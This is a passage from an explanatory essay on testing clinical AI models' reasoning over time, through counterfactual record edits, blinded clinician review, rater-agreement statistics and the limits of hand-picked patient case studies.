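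Edits can also test whether a written account is informative. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second language model predict how the first would answer an altered question, once with the first model's written reasoning and once with only its original answer. The reasoning is useful by this standard only if it improves the predictions. Training models to write more informative reasoning improved a measure of these predictions by 35 points when the alteration removed a planted hint, but raised accuracy by only 2 points for more varied alterations. The questions weren't about patients, but the same comparison would work for a case study. If readers can predict the effect of flattening the rise in creatinine as well from the risk score alone as they can with the account, the account has given them no information about how the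 model used the rise.

### Edits to hospital records

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, edited the structured records of 195 COVID-19 admissions by raising the patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation). Their transformer, trained on records from the University of Tokyo Hospital, generates a patient's future one entry at a time. They used it to simulate the next seven days 256 times for each edited record. A table listed the expected effect of each edit on deaths, long hospital stays and use of the antiviral drug remdesivir.

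Raising creatinine by 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL increased simulated deaths and reduced remdesivir use. Both effects were expected, the second because guidelines advised caution with the drug in patients with poor kidney function. Stays tended to get longer, but not significantly. Changing CRP moved all three outcomes as expected. Raising age clearly increased deaths only when the team added 15 years, and neither remdesivir use nor length of stay showed a consistent trend.

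These results support the claim that the model responds sensibly to a worse creatinine value. They don't show that it follows creatinine over time, because adding 3 mg/dL to a result raises both the level and the increase since the previous test, so a model that used only the latest value would respond the same way.

Another weakness is that Akagi and colleagues compared the simulated rates with the patients' actual outcomes, not with simulations of the unedited records. If the model overestimated deaths in general, deaths would appear to rise after any edit. Simulated deaths rose further with larger edits, so this is probably not the whole explanation, but a sham edit would have settled the question.

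In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used 1,001 intensive care admission notes from MIMIC-IV and made 166,731 edits, each changing one vital sign or demographic fact. For eight language models, they calculated how often the prediction moved in the expected direction, which they called the directional agreement rate. For example, changing a normal heart rate to a very high one should raise the predicted risk of death. They also tested short templates containing only the vital signs and demographic facts.

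For predictions of death, average agreement on vital signs was 67.1% with the full notes and 87.9% with the templates. A model whose predictions moved at random would score about 50%. The models responded in the right direction more often than chance, but less reliably when the vital sign was one detail among many, as it would be in a real record.

Agreement was quite separate from accuracy. With the full notes, Phi4-14B had the highest agreement of the eight models (73.1%) but the lowest accuracy (28%). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate (88%), but its agreement was only 64.6%. The agreement rate also counted movements of any size, and several models barely moved. Meditron3-Phi4-14B changed its predicted outcome after 0.6% of edits, yet its agreement was 69.8%. Requiring a minimum movement δ would prevent tiny changes from counting as successes.

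Some of the expected directions are also debatable. *DeVisE* treats a systolic blood pressure of 90–119 as normal and 120–139 as high, so a change from 105 to 130 should raise the risk of death. But the early-warning score used in UK hospitals gives one point for a pressure of 105 and none for 130, so by that score the change lowers the risk. A model that agreed with the UK score would count as wrong. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues leave reasoning over time to future work, and their edits change a single reading rather than a history.

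*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) starts with case studies, then runs a wider check on 86 records and five models. Developers of clinical models could do the same. The main analysis includes only cases that the model initially diagnosed correctly. In two groups of records involving an absence of recent travel, edits had a strong effect in only 11.6% and 5.6% of cases. Edits to skin findings had larger effects, but often by lowering the score of a competing diagnosis rather than changing the score of the correct one. A case study that reported only the correct diagnosis's score would miss this.

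### How an edit can mislead

The facts in a patient's record depend on each other. If developers raise an early creatinine from 0.9 to 2.1, they should also change the estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, and any note saying that the creatinine "was normal on admission". They may also need to add a diagnosis of acute kidney injury. If they leave the rest of the record unchanged, it will still indicate normal kidney function, and the prediction may hardly change even if the model does use the rise in creatinine.

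Changing all the linked facts together avoids the contradiction. The bedside-signal test does this by altering the heart rate in every signal at once, because a patient has only one heart rate. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) similarly allows an edit to a written case to change several passages if they repeat the same fact or directly contradict the new one. But if changing five entries together changes the prediction, the developers can't tell which of the five mattered. They should therefore report results with and without the linked changes. If only the joint edit has an effect, the model probably responds to the kidney problem but not specifically to the creatinine values in the account.

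An edit can also create a patient who could hardly exist, such as one whose creatinine is 7 but whose urea and potassium are normal. The training data contain few such patients, so the model's output for them is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. Developers can reduce this problem by using the history of a real patient of similar age with the same latest creatinine.

Borrowing data from another patient's record can leave a record unchanged. *DRIFT* (2026) swaps treatment sequences among 6,045 intensive care stays, but in each round 4,693 stays exchange one empty sequence for another. Only 22% of the records therefore change, which dilutes the average effect. Developers should calculate agreement only for the records that changed.

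The most avoidable problem is choosing which edits to report after seeing the results, the kind of selective reporting that Hinns and colleagues studied. If a model responds at random to ten edits of one patient's record, there is a 95% chance that at least three will move the prediction in the expected direction.

Developers can also revise their expectations after seeing the results. When editing patients' ages failed to produce two of the expected effects, Akagi and colleagues suggested that the patients were already old and that infection rules had kept even mild cases in hospital. They concluded that the model might have correctly captured how little age mattered. That could be true, but a test is weak if either result counts in the model's favour. Checking the new explanation would require another prediction, such as a larger effect of age among younger patients.

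### Edits to exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) also used edits to test language models, using medical exam questions. It studied "counterfactual fragility", a model's inability to find a small, realistic change to a case that would alter its answer. The researchers gave six models 150 MedQA questions. After a model answered, they named a different option and asked it to make the smallest plausible change that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. An attempt was valid if the answer changed to the new option and the edit was small and plausible.

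Only 228 of 900 attempted edits (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B did best, making valid edits in 63.3% of its attempts and answering 87.1% of the original questions correctly. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but made valid edits in 10.0% of its attempts. Of the 672 failed attempts, 385 left the answer unchanged, 175 changed too much of the case, 104 merely asserted the new answer, and 8 were unreadable.

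In a successful example from the paper, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the right dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed one, GPT-4o mini had to alter a case of inflammatory bowel disease so that a different biopsy finding would be correct. It changed the patient from a man to a woman, then gave the same answer as before. That answer was still right because the patient's sex doesn't affect which finding is most specific, so the mistake was in the edit. The 25.3% therefore mainly measures how well models write edits, not how well they respond to them. For a patient case study, the developers or independent clinicians should write the edits.

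Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence giving the patient's sex and ethnic group, using six combinations. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The paper's rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, which is higher than the overall rate, so they probably measure something else, such as the share of questions with at least one changed answer.

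The added sentence wasn't always a neutral edit. It usually made the patient 45 years old if the question didn't open with an age in the expected form. One altered question began by saying that a 45-year-old white man "presents with" a 25-year-old woman. Some of the changes in the models' answers were probably random, since the models ran at a setting that varies their output. One of the models, OpenBioLLM-8B, was also the least consistent in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. No clinician checked the results, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgements.

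#### When the right answer disappears

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead of the facts about the patient. They took 100 MedQA questions, replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. They argued that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical facts are the same.

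All six models did worse. The two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Newer models have the same weakness. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models after replacing the right answer with "None of the Above". On MedQA questions with four wrong options, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 51.0% and GPT-5.2's from 90.5% to 65.0%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases in which the right diagnosis was missing from the list. When "None of the above" was available, GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of these cases and GPT-6 Sol in none. Zero out of 18 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

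Removing the options altogether also lowers scores. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that the average accuracy of 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. Part of this fall is unavoidable because some questions have no single answer without the list of options. For example, the bowel disease question asks which of five findings is the most specific.

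Bedi and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of pattern matching. The models clearly relied on seeing a familiar right answer, but the edited questions are also harder. A model can choose the best of several options just by ranking them, but to choose "none" it must decide that every other option is wrong, including one that may be nearly right. Bedi and colleagues didn't test whether doctors' scores would fall too. Their edit also leaves the facts about the patient unchanged, so it can't show how a model would respond if the patient's condition had developed differently.

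### Changing the prediction and changing the patient

An edit that lowers a predicted risk doesn't show that making the same change in real life would help the patient. Suppose developers delete an order for dialysis from a record, and the predicted risk of death falls because the model has learned that patients on dialysis are sicker than others. Withholding dialysis from this patient could still be fatal. Similarly, simulated remdesivir use fell in the Tokyo study because doctors had followed advice about kidney function, so the fall doesn't show whether the drug works.

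*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) tests a model by giving it different treatment sequences from the same starting point, and describes the result as a measure of the model's sensitivity, not of the treatments' effects. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) says that giving a model repeated measurements isn't enough to answer questions about interventions. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) treats forecasting, simulating a treatment and comparing alternative treatments as separate abilities that need different evidence.

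Claim 4 requires only that the model's output change in the clinically right direction, so developers can test it without knowing what any treatment does. They should edit measurements rather than treatments, and ask what a clinician would predict from the altered record. If a model passed all the creatinine edits in a large random sample and stayed stable under neutral ones, that would be strong evidence for claim 4, but only for creatinine and the chosen outcome. Akagi and colleagues and *DeVisE* don't provide this evidence, because neither kept the latest value fixed while changing the history.

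A model could pass every creatinine edit just by subtracting an earlier value from the latest one and allowing for the time between them, which is much simpler than what a doctor does. A harder test would use a trend whose meaning depends on the rest of the record. If creatinine falls from 4.0 to 2.1, the kidneys may be recovering, but dialysis also removes creatinine from the blood. Developers could add dialysis sessions just before the fall and predict that the model will then treat the fall as less reassuring. A model that only subtracts would fail this test, because the creatinine values are the same in both records.

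## Review by clinicians who do not know the outcome or the source

In a typical patient case study, the people who built the model also judge its explanation, and they already know what happened to the patient. In a blinded review, outside clinicians judge the explanation without knowing its source, the patient's outcome or whether the model's prediction was right.

### Designing the review

Suppose developers claim that their model predicts kidney failure by following how each patient's disease changes over time. To test whether its explanations convince clinicians, they use a computer to pick 60 random patients from the test set, including patients for whom the prediction was wrong. Every record stops at the moment of prediction, so the clinicians see the model's risk estimate but not whether it was right. Plaum and colleagues found that doctors often judge the same care more favourably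 when the patient did well, and the same bias may affect how they judge a model.

The raters should be clinicians who regularly treat the disease and had no part in building the model or writing the paper. Ideally, they also don't know what result the developers hope for.

For each patient, the raters compare the real explanation with decoys in the same format. Without decoys, a high rating is hard to interpret, because clinicians might approve of any tidy list of kidney-related entries. What a preference for the real explanation shows depends on the decoy:

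| Source of the decoy | What a preference for the real explanation would show |
|---|---|
| Another patient | The explanation fits this patient in particular |
| An untrained copy of the model | Training made the explanation more convincing |
| A model trained on shuffled visits | Knowing the order of visits made it more convincing |
| A clinician who read the record | Raters find it more convincing than a colleague's account |

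Reviewers can recognize a decoy borrowed from another patient if it mentions a drug that the patient in the case study never took. The developers should therefore borrow from someone with nearly the same diagnoses and drugs whose disease took a different course. For claims about time, the most useful decoy comes from the model trained on shuffled visits, because that model has the same entries and lacks only their order.

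Raters may also recognise a source by its style. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which compared doctors with AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also used a language model to put all the treatment plans into one template, and checked 270 of the resulting texts by hand. When asked to guess the source, raters were right 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). That interval is compatible with pure guessing, but also with raters recognising the source in more than a third of cases.

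In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) let their two raters answer "can't tell" when asked for the source, and both did so about 84% of the time. The researchers called the blinding successful, but one rater named the right source 14.8% of the time. If these are percentages of all responses, that rater guessed wrong less than 2% of the time, so about nine in ten of the rater's guesses were right. Developers should report how often raters' guesses were right as well as how often they answered "can't tell", and check whether the result holds without the cases whose source the raters identified.

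The developers also write the scoring questions before anyone sees an explanation. The questions are specific, because two clinicians could agree on them more easily than on "Is this good clinical reasoning?" They cover whether the explanation names something that changed between two visits, whether it gives the direction of that change correctly, and whether the change supports the predicted risk. At least two clinicians answer the questions separately for every case, so the developers can check whether they agree.

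### Measuring agreement

For ratings in categories, such as yes or no, Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or noise.

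The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two clinicians each call 90 of 100 explanations convincing and give the same answer for 84 of the 100. If each had approved 90% at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

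In the study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, two physicians agreed on 86% of their ratings of the tests a language model proposed, but kappa was 0.28 because they rated nearly all the choices as correct. For the model's lists of possible diagnoses, they agreed on 84% of ratings and kappa was 0.66. Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because if almost every case gets the same rating, much of their agreement could be due to chance. Decoys also help with this because they give the raters some bad explanations to reject.

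### What 39 out of 60 would mean

Suppose 60 pairs each contain a real explanation and a decoy for the same patient, with one judgement per pair. The raters pick the real explanation in 39 pairs, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 76%. Raters who guessed would do at least this well about 1.4% of the time, so the real explanations are probably more convincing than the decoys.

The difference is modest, though. If the raters could tell the two apart in some pairs and guessed in the rest, a result of 65% would mean they could tell them apart in 30% of pairs (0.30 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.65).

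The interval is also valid only if the 60 judgements are independent. If the developers used 30 pairs with two raters each, and the two raters' choices had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 judgements would carry only as much information as 60 / 1.5 = 40 independent ones. The interval would then run from just under 50% to 78% and would no longer exclude the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining results from different decoys can hide the most important one. Suppose the developers used 20 pairs for each of three decoys, and the raters chose the real explanation in 18 pairs against another patient's, 11 against an untrained model's and 10 against one from a model trained on shuffled visits. The total is still 39 of 60, but the raters did no better than chance against the decoy that lacked the order of visits, so the result shows only that the explanations fit the right patient.

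If all 60 decoys had come from the model trained on shuffled visits, 39 correct choices would be evidence that training on visits in their original order makes the explanations more convincing. Showing that the order affected the predictions would still require a test on the model itself.

### Convincing explanations can still be false

The main limit of blinded review is that it measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Hiding the source and the outcome removes some biases, but raters still don't know how the model produced its prediction. They may well prefer a decoy written by a kidney specialist who read the record and explained why the patient is at risk, even though the specialist has no idea what the model did.

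High ratings don't guarantee accuracy either. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024) compares an earlier version of AMIE with general cardiologists on 204 patients. Specialists preferred AMIE's assessments in five of ten areas and rated the two about equal in the rest, but they found clinically significant errors more often in AMIE's.

### Asking clinicians to predict the model

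A different task gets closer to faithfulness. Clinicians read an explanation and then predict what the model will do with an altered record. Hase and Potts used a language model as the predictor, but clinicians can take the same role:

1. The developers edit each record, for example by raising earlier creatinine values to match the latest one, and run the model on both versions.
2. Clinicians see the original record, the original risk and the edit. One group gets nothing else, another also gets the real explanation, and another gets a decoy.
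3. Each clinician predicts whether the risk will rise, fall or stay about the same.
4. The developers compare how often each group is right.

The group without an explanation is essential, because clinicians can often guess how a sensible model would respond.

Suppose a model estimates risk from the average of a patient's creatinine values, but its explanation attributes the high risk to a sharp rise from 0.9 to 2.1. Clinicians would find this convincing and predict that removing the rise will lower the risk estimate. But removing the rise by raising the early values increases the average, so the estimate goes up. The clinicians would have predicted this correctly from a dull statement that the model averages all the readings, so the convincing explanation made their predictions worse.

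Developers should include edits in the sample to which the model responded unexpectedly. If every response is the one that medical training would suggest, clinicians will predict well without an explanation, and even a good one can improve their predictions only slightly. The study also needs to be fairly large. If clinicians are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, developers need about 150 independent predictions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

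An explanation can pass this test without being completely faithful, because it might predict the model's behaviour only for the kinds of edit that the developers tried. Still, a false explanation is much more likely to fail this test than to fail a rating exercise.

### What existing rubrics measure

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) surveyed the tools for scoring such reasoning. It divided clinical reasoning into six parts: summarising the patient's problem, combining information over time, responding to changed facts, choosing diagnoses and treatments, expressing uncertainty, and giving reasons that faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The survey found no tool that covers all six.

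Existing tools are strongest on summarising the problem and on diagnosis and treatment. The main tool for information over time is TIMER-Eval, whose questions require evidence from several dates in a record. It tests whether answers keep to the right period, identify trends and preserve the order of events. It doesn't test whether a model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one. For example, a biopsy may rule out a cancer that an earlier note listed as suspected, and a model that merely adds up entries would count both entries.

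The choice of questions also matters. In MedAlign, an older benchmark, 55.3% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, so a model could do fairly well while neglecting much of the history. TIMER-Eval spreads its questions across the timeline to address this.

Jiang and colleagues found faithfulness to be the weakest area. They identified only one clinical study that tested it directly, in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps from exam questions. For responses to changed facts, they found a set of 217 paired cases, all from maternal and child health and none based on a long record. They may have missed some tools because a single reviewer screened the sources and they didn't keep a complete search log.

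The survey also shows why any report should include rater agreement. IDEA, a rubric for medical students' admission notes, had intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64. A revised version reached 0.84 in a later study, which suggests that better-defined questions can help, although the notes and raters also differed. An audit of 21 language models acting as judges found that simple agreement was higher than kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

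In September 2026, the same three researchers proposed their own rubric, with seven domains each scored from 1 to 5, in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. The time domain covers whether a response keeps to the relevant period, identifies trends, puts events in order, and correctly judges whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating. A response scores 1 on trends if it misses an important one or gets its direction wrong. It scores 5 if it gets the direction right and, where the data allow, explains the size and clinical importance of the change.

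Several of the rules would suit a review of patient case studies. Raters judge a diagnosis by what was known at the time, not by what the patient turned out to have. Case authors decide in advance which errors would be critical to safety, and a high total score can't offset one. But the questions about time describe only scores of 1, 3 and 5, so anyone using the full scale would need to define 2 and 4 before scoring.

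Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric or whether its scores are valid. They also state that the rubric measures only the reasoning expressed in a response, and that testing faithfulness requires a separate experiment that changes the evidence. This limit matters for patient case studies because a language model given a patient's record and risk score could write an account that deserves 5 on every question about time, even if the risk model used only the latest creatinine.

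### AICare in two specialties

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested explanations on clinicians using a much fairer selection of patients than most case studies do. Their system, AICare, predicts death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots the predicted risk at each visit as a line, lists the most heavily weighted measurements, and uses a separate language model to write a summary.

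The 16 participants were three obstetricians and 13 doctors, nurses and trainees in nephrology. Each assessed ten real patients, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. The researchers drew the cases from patients the model had not been trained on, using random sampling stratified by outcome. They included cases the model predicted wrongly and didn't tell participants the outcomes.

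Participants reported a significantly lower mental workload with AICare (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their assessments (p = 0.018). The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital, who each assessed five cases with AICare and five without it. They were right in 29 of 40 assessments (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it (p = 0.619). Senior clinicians were more accurate with AICare (80% compared with 56%) and junior clinicians were less accurate (60% compared with 73.3%), but neither difference was significant.

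The paper also says that five of the ten patients behind these figures died and five survived, but the model's reported results for them are possible only if three died and seven survived. The study therefore shows that clinicians felt more confident, but not that they had good reason to.

Clinicians gave the line of risk over time the highest rating for usefulness, 82.8 out of 100. One nurse called the trend "far more valuable than a single score". But a model that used only the current visit's measurements would also produce a rising line as a patient got worse. The study had no decoys, and participants knew when they were using AICare, so it measures usefulness and trust rather than reasoning over time. In a follow-up, the researchers could show some clinicians the line from a model with no access to earlier visits and ask whether they notice the difference.

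### Comparisons with physicians

Several research teams have asked blinded clinicians to compare the work of language models and physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used records from 79 randomly selected emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians listed possible diagnoses using the information available at three points, and two other physicians rated the lists. These are the percentages that contained the right diagnosis or something very close:

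| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7 | 75.9 | 68.4 |

The results changed little in the version that *Science* published in April 2026. According to epocrates, that version covers 76 cases, and the model scored 67.1% at arrival, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

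This is good evidence of diagnostic ability on real records, but not of reasoning over time. All three points come from a single emergency visit, and each had more information available than the last. A model that started afresh at each point would improve in the same way. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro also noted that the task was to give a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

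In the AMIE study by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, AMIE interviewed 100 patients before an urgent care appointment, and the researchers analysed the 98 who attended. Three blinded physicians rated each case and found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses, or in whether their treatment plans were appropriate and safe. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

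The doctors had received AMIE's conversation and its suggested diagnoses before seeing the patient, which may have made the two sets of answers more alike. Each appointment concerned a single complaint, so the study tests the quality of an answer, not reasoning across visits. It does include one error about time, in which AMIE described a patient's past operation as still to come and the supervising doctor corrected it.

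Other blinded comparisons also test only the quality of what the models write:

- *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) uses 60 real outpatient cases and five senior raters. The researchers chose the cases as "representative", which is weaker than drawing them at random.
- In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians reviewed 85 cases and scored all four versions of an AI system above the physicians' own answers. A language model acting as judge ranked the four versions differently, so it couldn't simply have replaced the physicians.
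- *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Total scores didn't differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's.
- Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used 99 emergency visits. The task involved a patient's longer history, which the model had to condense into one sentence, but raters scored accuracy, completeness and usefulness, not whether the model had followed a change.

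#### Three visits with the same patient

The closest comparison to a test of longitudinal reasoning is the one that Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, which Nature Asia lists as published in *Nature* in June 2026. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a patient's condition develops over three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. Trained actors played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. AMIE kept a running summary of the patient from visit to visit. Ten specialists, who didn't know which conversations were AMIE's, rated the plans. These are some of the percentages that they rated favourably, with AMIE's first:

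| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94 and 67 | 90 and 70 | 91 and 70 |
| Tests precise enough | 91 and 91 | 99 and 84 | 100 and 88 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89 and 75 | 91 and 76 | 93 and 81 |

The scenarios require a doctor or model to adjust a plan as the disease changes, and one of the rating questions covers memory of earlier visits. The study therefore tests performance over time, which the other comparisons don't. It gives less information about how much AMIE's use of the history contributed to its results. AMIE led in the precision of tests only after the first visit, as one would expect if it made better use of earlier visits. But on the overall appropriateness of the plan, AMIE led by 88% to 74% at the first visit, when there was no history from earlier visits to use, and had no significant lead later.

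The blinding was also incomplete, because the specialists saw all three visits at once and could judge the first plan knowing how the illness had developed. This applied to both AMIE and the doctors, but hindsight could still favour the side that listed more possibilities at the start. The visits were only a day or two apart in real time, which, as Palepu and colleagues acknowledge, probably made it easier for the doctors to remember the patient.

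*Nature*'s referees raised further problems in the *Peer Review File* (2026). One asked whether the researchers had measured agreement between raters or used only one rater per case, and objected that nobody outside the team had validated the rubric for management reasoning. The same referee read some of the conversations and questioned the human baseline, describing a doctor who jumped to a conclusion in a case of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions.

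The referee also found that AMIE's written reasoning for a patient with depression wrongly included a recommendation to explain the symptoms of heart attack and stroke. The researchers agreed that this was irrelevant but replied that it hadn't reached the final plan. Specialists who rated only the conversation and the plan would have missed it.

A small addition would test AMIE's use of history more directly. The researchers could run the third visit with and without AMIE's notes from the first two, keep everything else the same, and ask specialists to compare the plans without knowing which plan used the notes.

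## What a chosen case can still establish, and how to report one

Many papers will keep showing one or two hand-picked patients, since random samples, edits and blinded reviews take much more work. A hand-picked case can be good evidence for a claim that a single patient can settle.

### What one patient can settle

A single case can prove that something is possible. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, RETAIN's risk estimate fell. This proves that visit order can change the model's output, which a heat map alone would not have shown. It doesn't matter that they chose the patient, because the claim is only that order affects the output for at least one patient.

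One case can also expose a bug or a data leak. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital, and one patient's input includes a code for brain death that staff added after discharge. The same program prepares every record, so the fault probably affects other patients too. Developers still have to count the affected records to learn how much the leak inflated the model's accuracy.

A puzzling case can suggest a hypothesis. If a model misses a man whose only heart-failure code is ten years old, its developers might suspect that it gives too little weight to old diagnoses. They should test this hypothesis on other patients, because the case that suggested it will fit even if the hypothesis is false.

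Cases can also show readers what a model's output looks like, though an ordinary patient usually does this better than the clearest one.

### Chosen failures and chosen successes

Suppose a paper claims that a model's risk estimate always rises when a patient's creatinine rises and nothing else changes. One patient whose estimate falls is enough to refute this, even if a critic searched 5,000 records to find him.

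If the paper claims only that the estimate usually rises, one success chosen from a large pool barely supports the claim. The critic's patient doesn't refute this weaker claim either, since a model that is right for 99% of the 5,000 patients still fails for 50 of them. Hand-picked cases can disprove claims that something always or never happens, but they are poor evidence about rates, because a long enough search will find both successes and failures.

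Critics have to check an apparent failure as carefully as developers should check an apparent success. A model's risk estimate for a real patient might fall while creatinine rises because an infection has cleared up, so changing only the creatinine in the record is a cleaner test. An odd-looking heat map may also result from a fault in the display rather than in the model.

Many papers don't say how often their claim holds. "The model captures disease progression" could mean that it sometimes does or that it usually does. Readers will probably assume it usually does, but a single case can show at most that it sometimes does.

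### The clinical case report

In June 1981, the CDC described five previously healthy young men in Los Angeles with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, in what is now known as the first published report of AIDS. The men were not a random sample, so their cases could not show how common the disease was. They were still strong evidence of something new, because this pneumonia almost never occurs in healthy young adults.

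A patient case study usually lacks that advantage. Without a null comparison, nobody knows how often models that don't reason over time produce persuasive displays. The doctors in Los Angeles had also confirmed the infection with biopsies, whereas a heat map is only indirect evidence of how a model works.

A patient case study can be a good reason to do a larger study, but it can't replace one. Similarly, after the first reported case of a disease, epidemiologists need larger studies to find out how common it is and what causes it.

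### A defence of explanations that don't match the model

Developers could reply that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be worth publishing. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) makes the best case for this view. Post hoc explanations, such as LIME and SHAP scores, are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Critics say these only approximate the model's reasoning, so they give users a false sense of understanding and may lead users to trust wrong outputs.

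The defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Post hoc explanations don't replicate a model's exact reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues accept this.
2. An explanation can be useful without doing so. Human experts' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgements, yet we rely on them. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.
3. Post hoc explanations have helped people in practice. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.
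4. The main risks, overreliance and bias, also apply to human explanations, and developers can reduce them. For example, they can make clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.
5. Post hoc explanations are therefore a useful tool in medicine, though not a complete solution.

The conclusion is reasonable, although the evidence for the third premise is mixed. Jabbour and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations when a model was biased. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite studies in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse, and they say more research is needed on when explanations help.

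In Fan and colleagues' tests, SHAP and integrated gradients consistently beat random highlighting, so the critics also overstate when they say that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is chance.

Even if the whole defence succeeds, it doesn't show that a model reasons over time. Whether a model does so depends on how it reached its output, and according to the defence's first premise, the explanation doesn't reproduce that process. The defence can justify showing heat maps to clinicians, but not inferring from them that the model reasons over time.

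In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technology. The manager cites a real lack of money, but the true reason is a worry about how the changes would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is still a good justification, but it doesn't reliably predict what the manager will do, because the manager would still refuse if money became available.

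A case study is flawed if it attributes a model's high predicted risk of dialysis to a doubling of creatinine when the model used only the latest value.

Asking for experimental evidence that a model uses the order of symptoms holds it to the same standard as doctors. A psychologist studying whether doctors use that order would also need an experiment, and couldn't just take their word for it. A hospital can still reasonably rely on a doctor whose explanations are imperfect, because it also knows the doctor's training and results.

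Wang and Yin's finding is the most helpful for developers, but developers would have to show the same benefit with their own model and a fair sample of patients.

### A chosen case with an experiment behind it

Lindsey and colleagues also hand-picked their medical case, but tested it by changing the model's internal state. Their prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, which one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

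The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but the researchers found active internal features for it. These features received their strongest input from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause similar pain, were also active.

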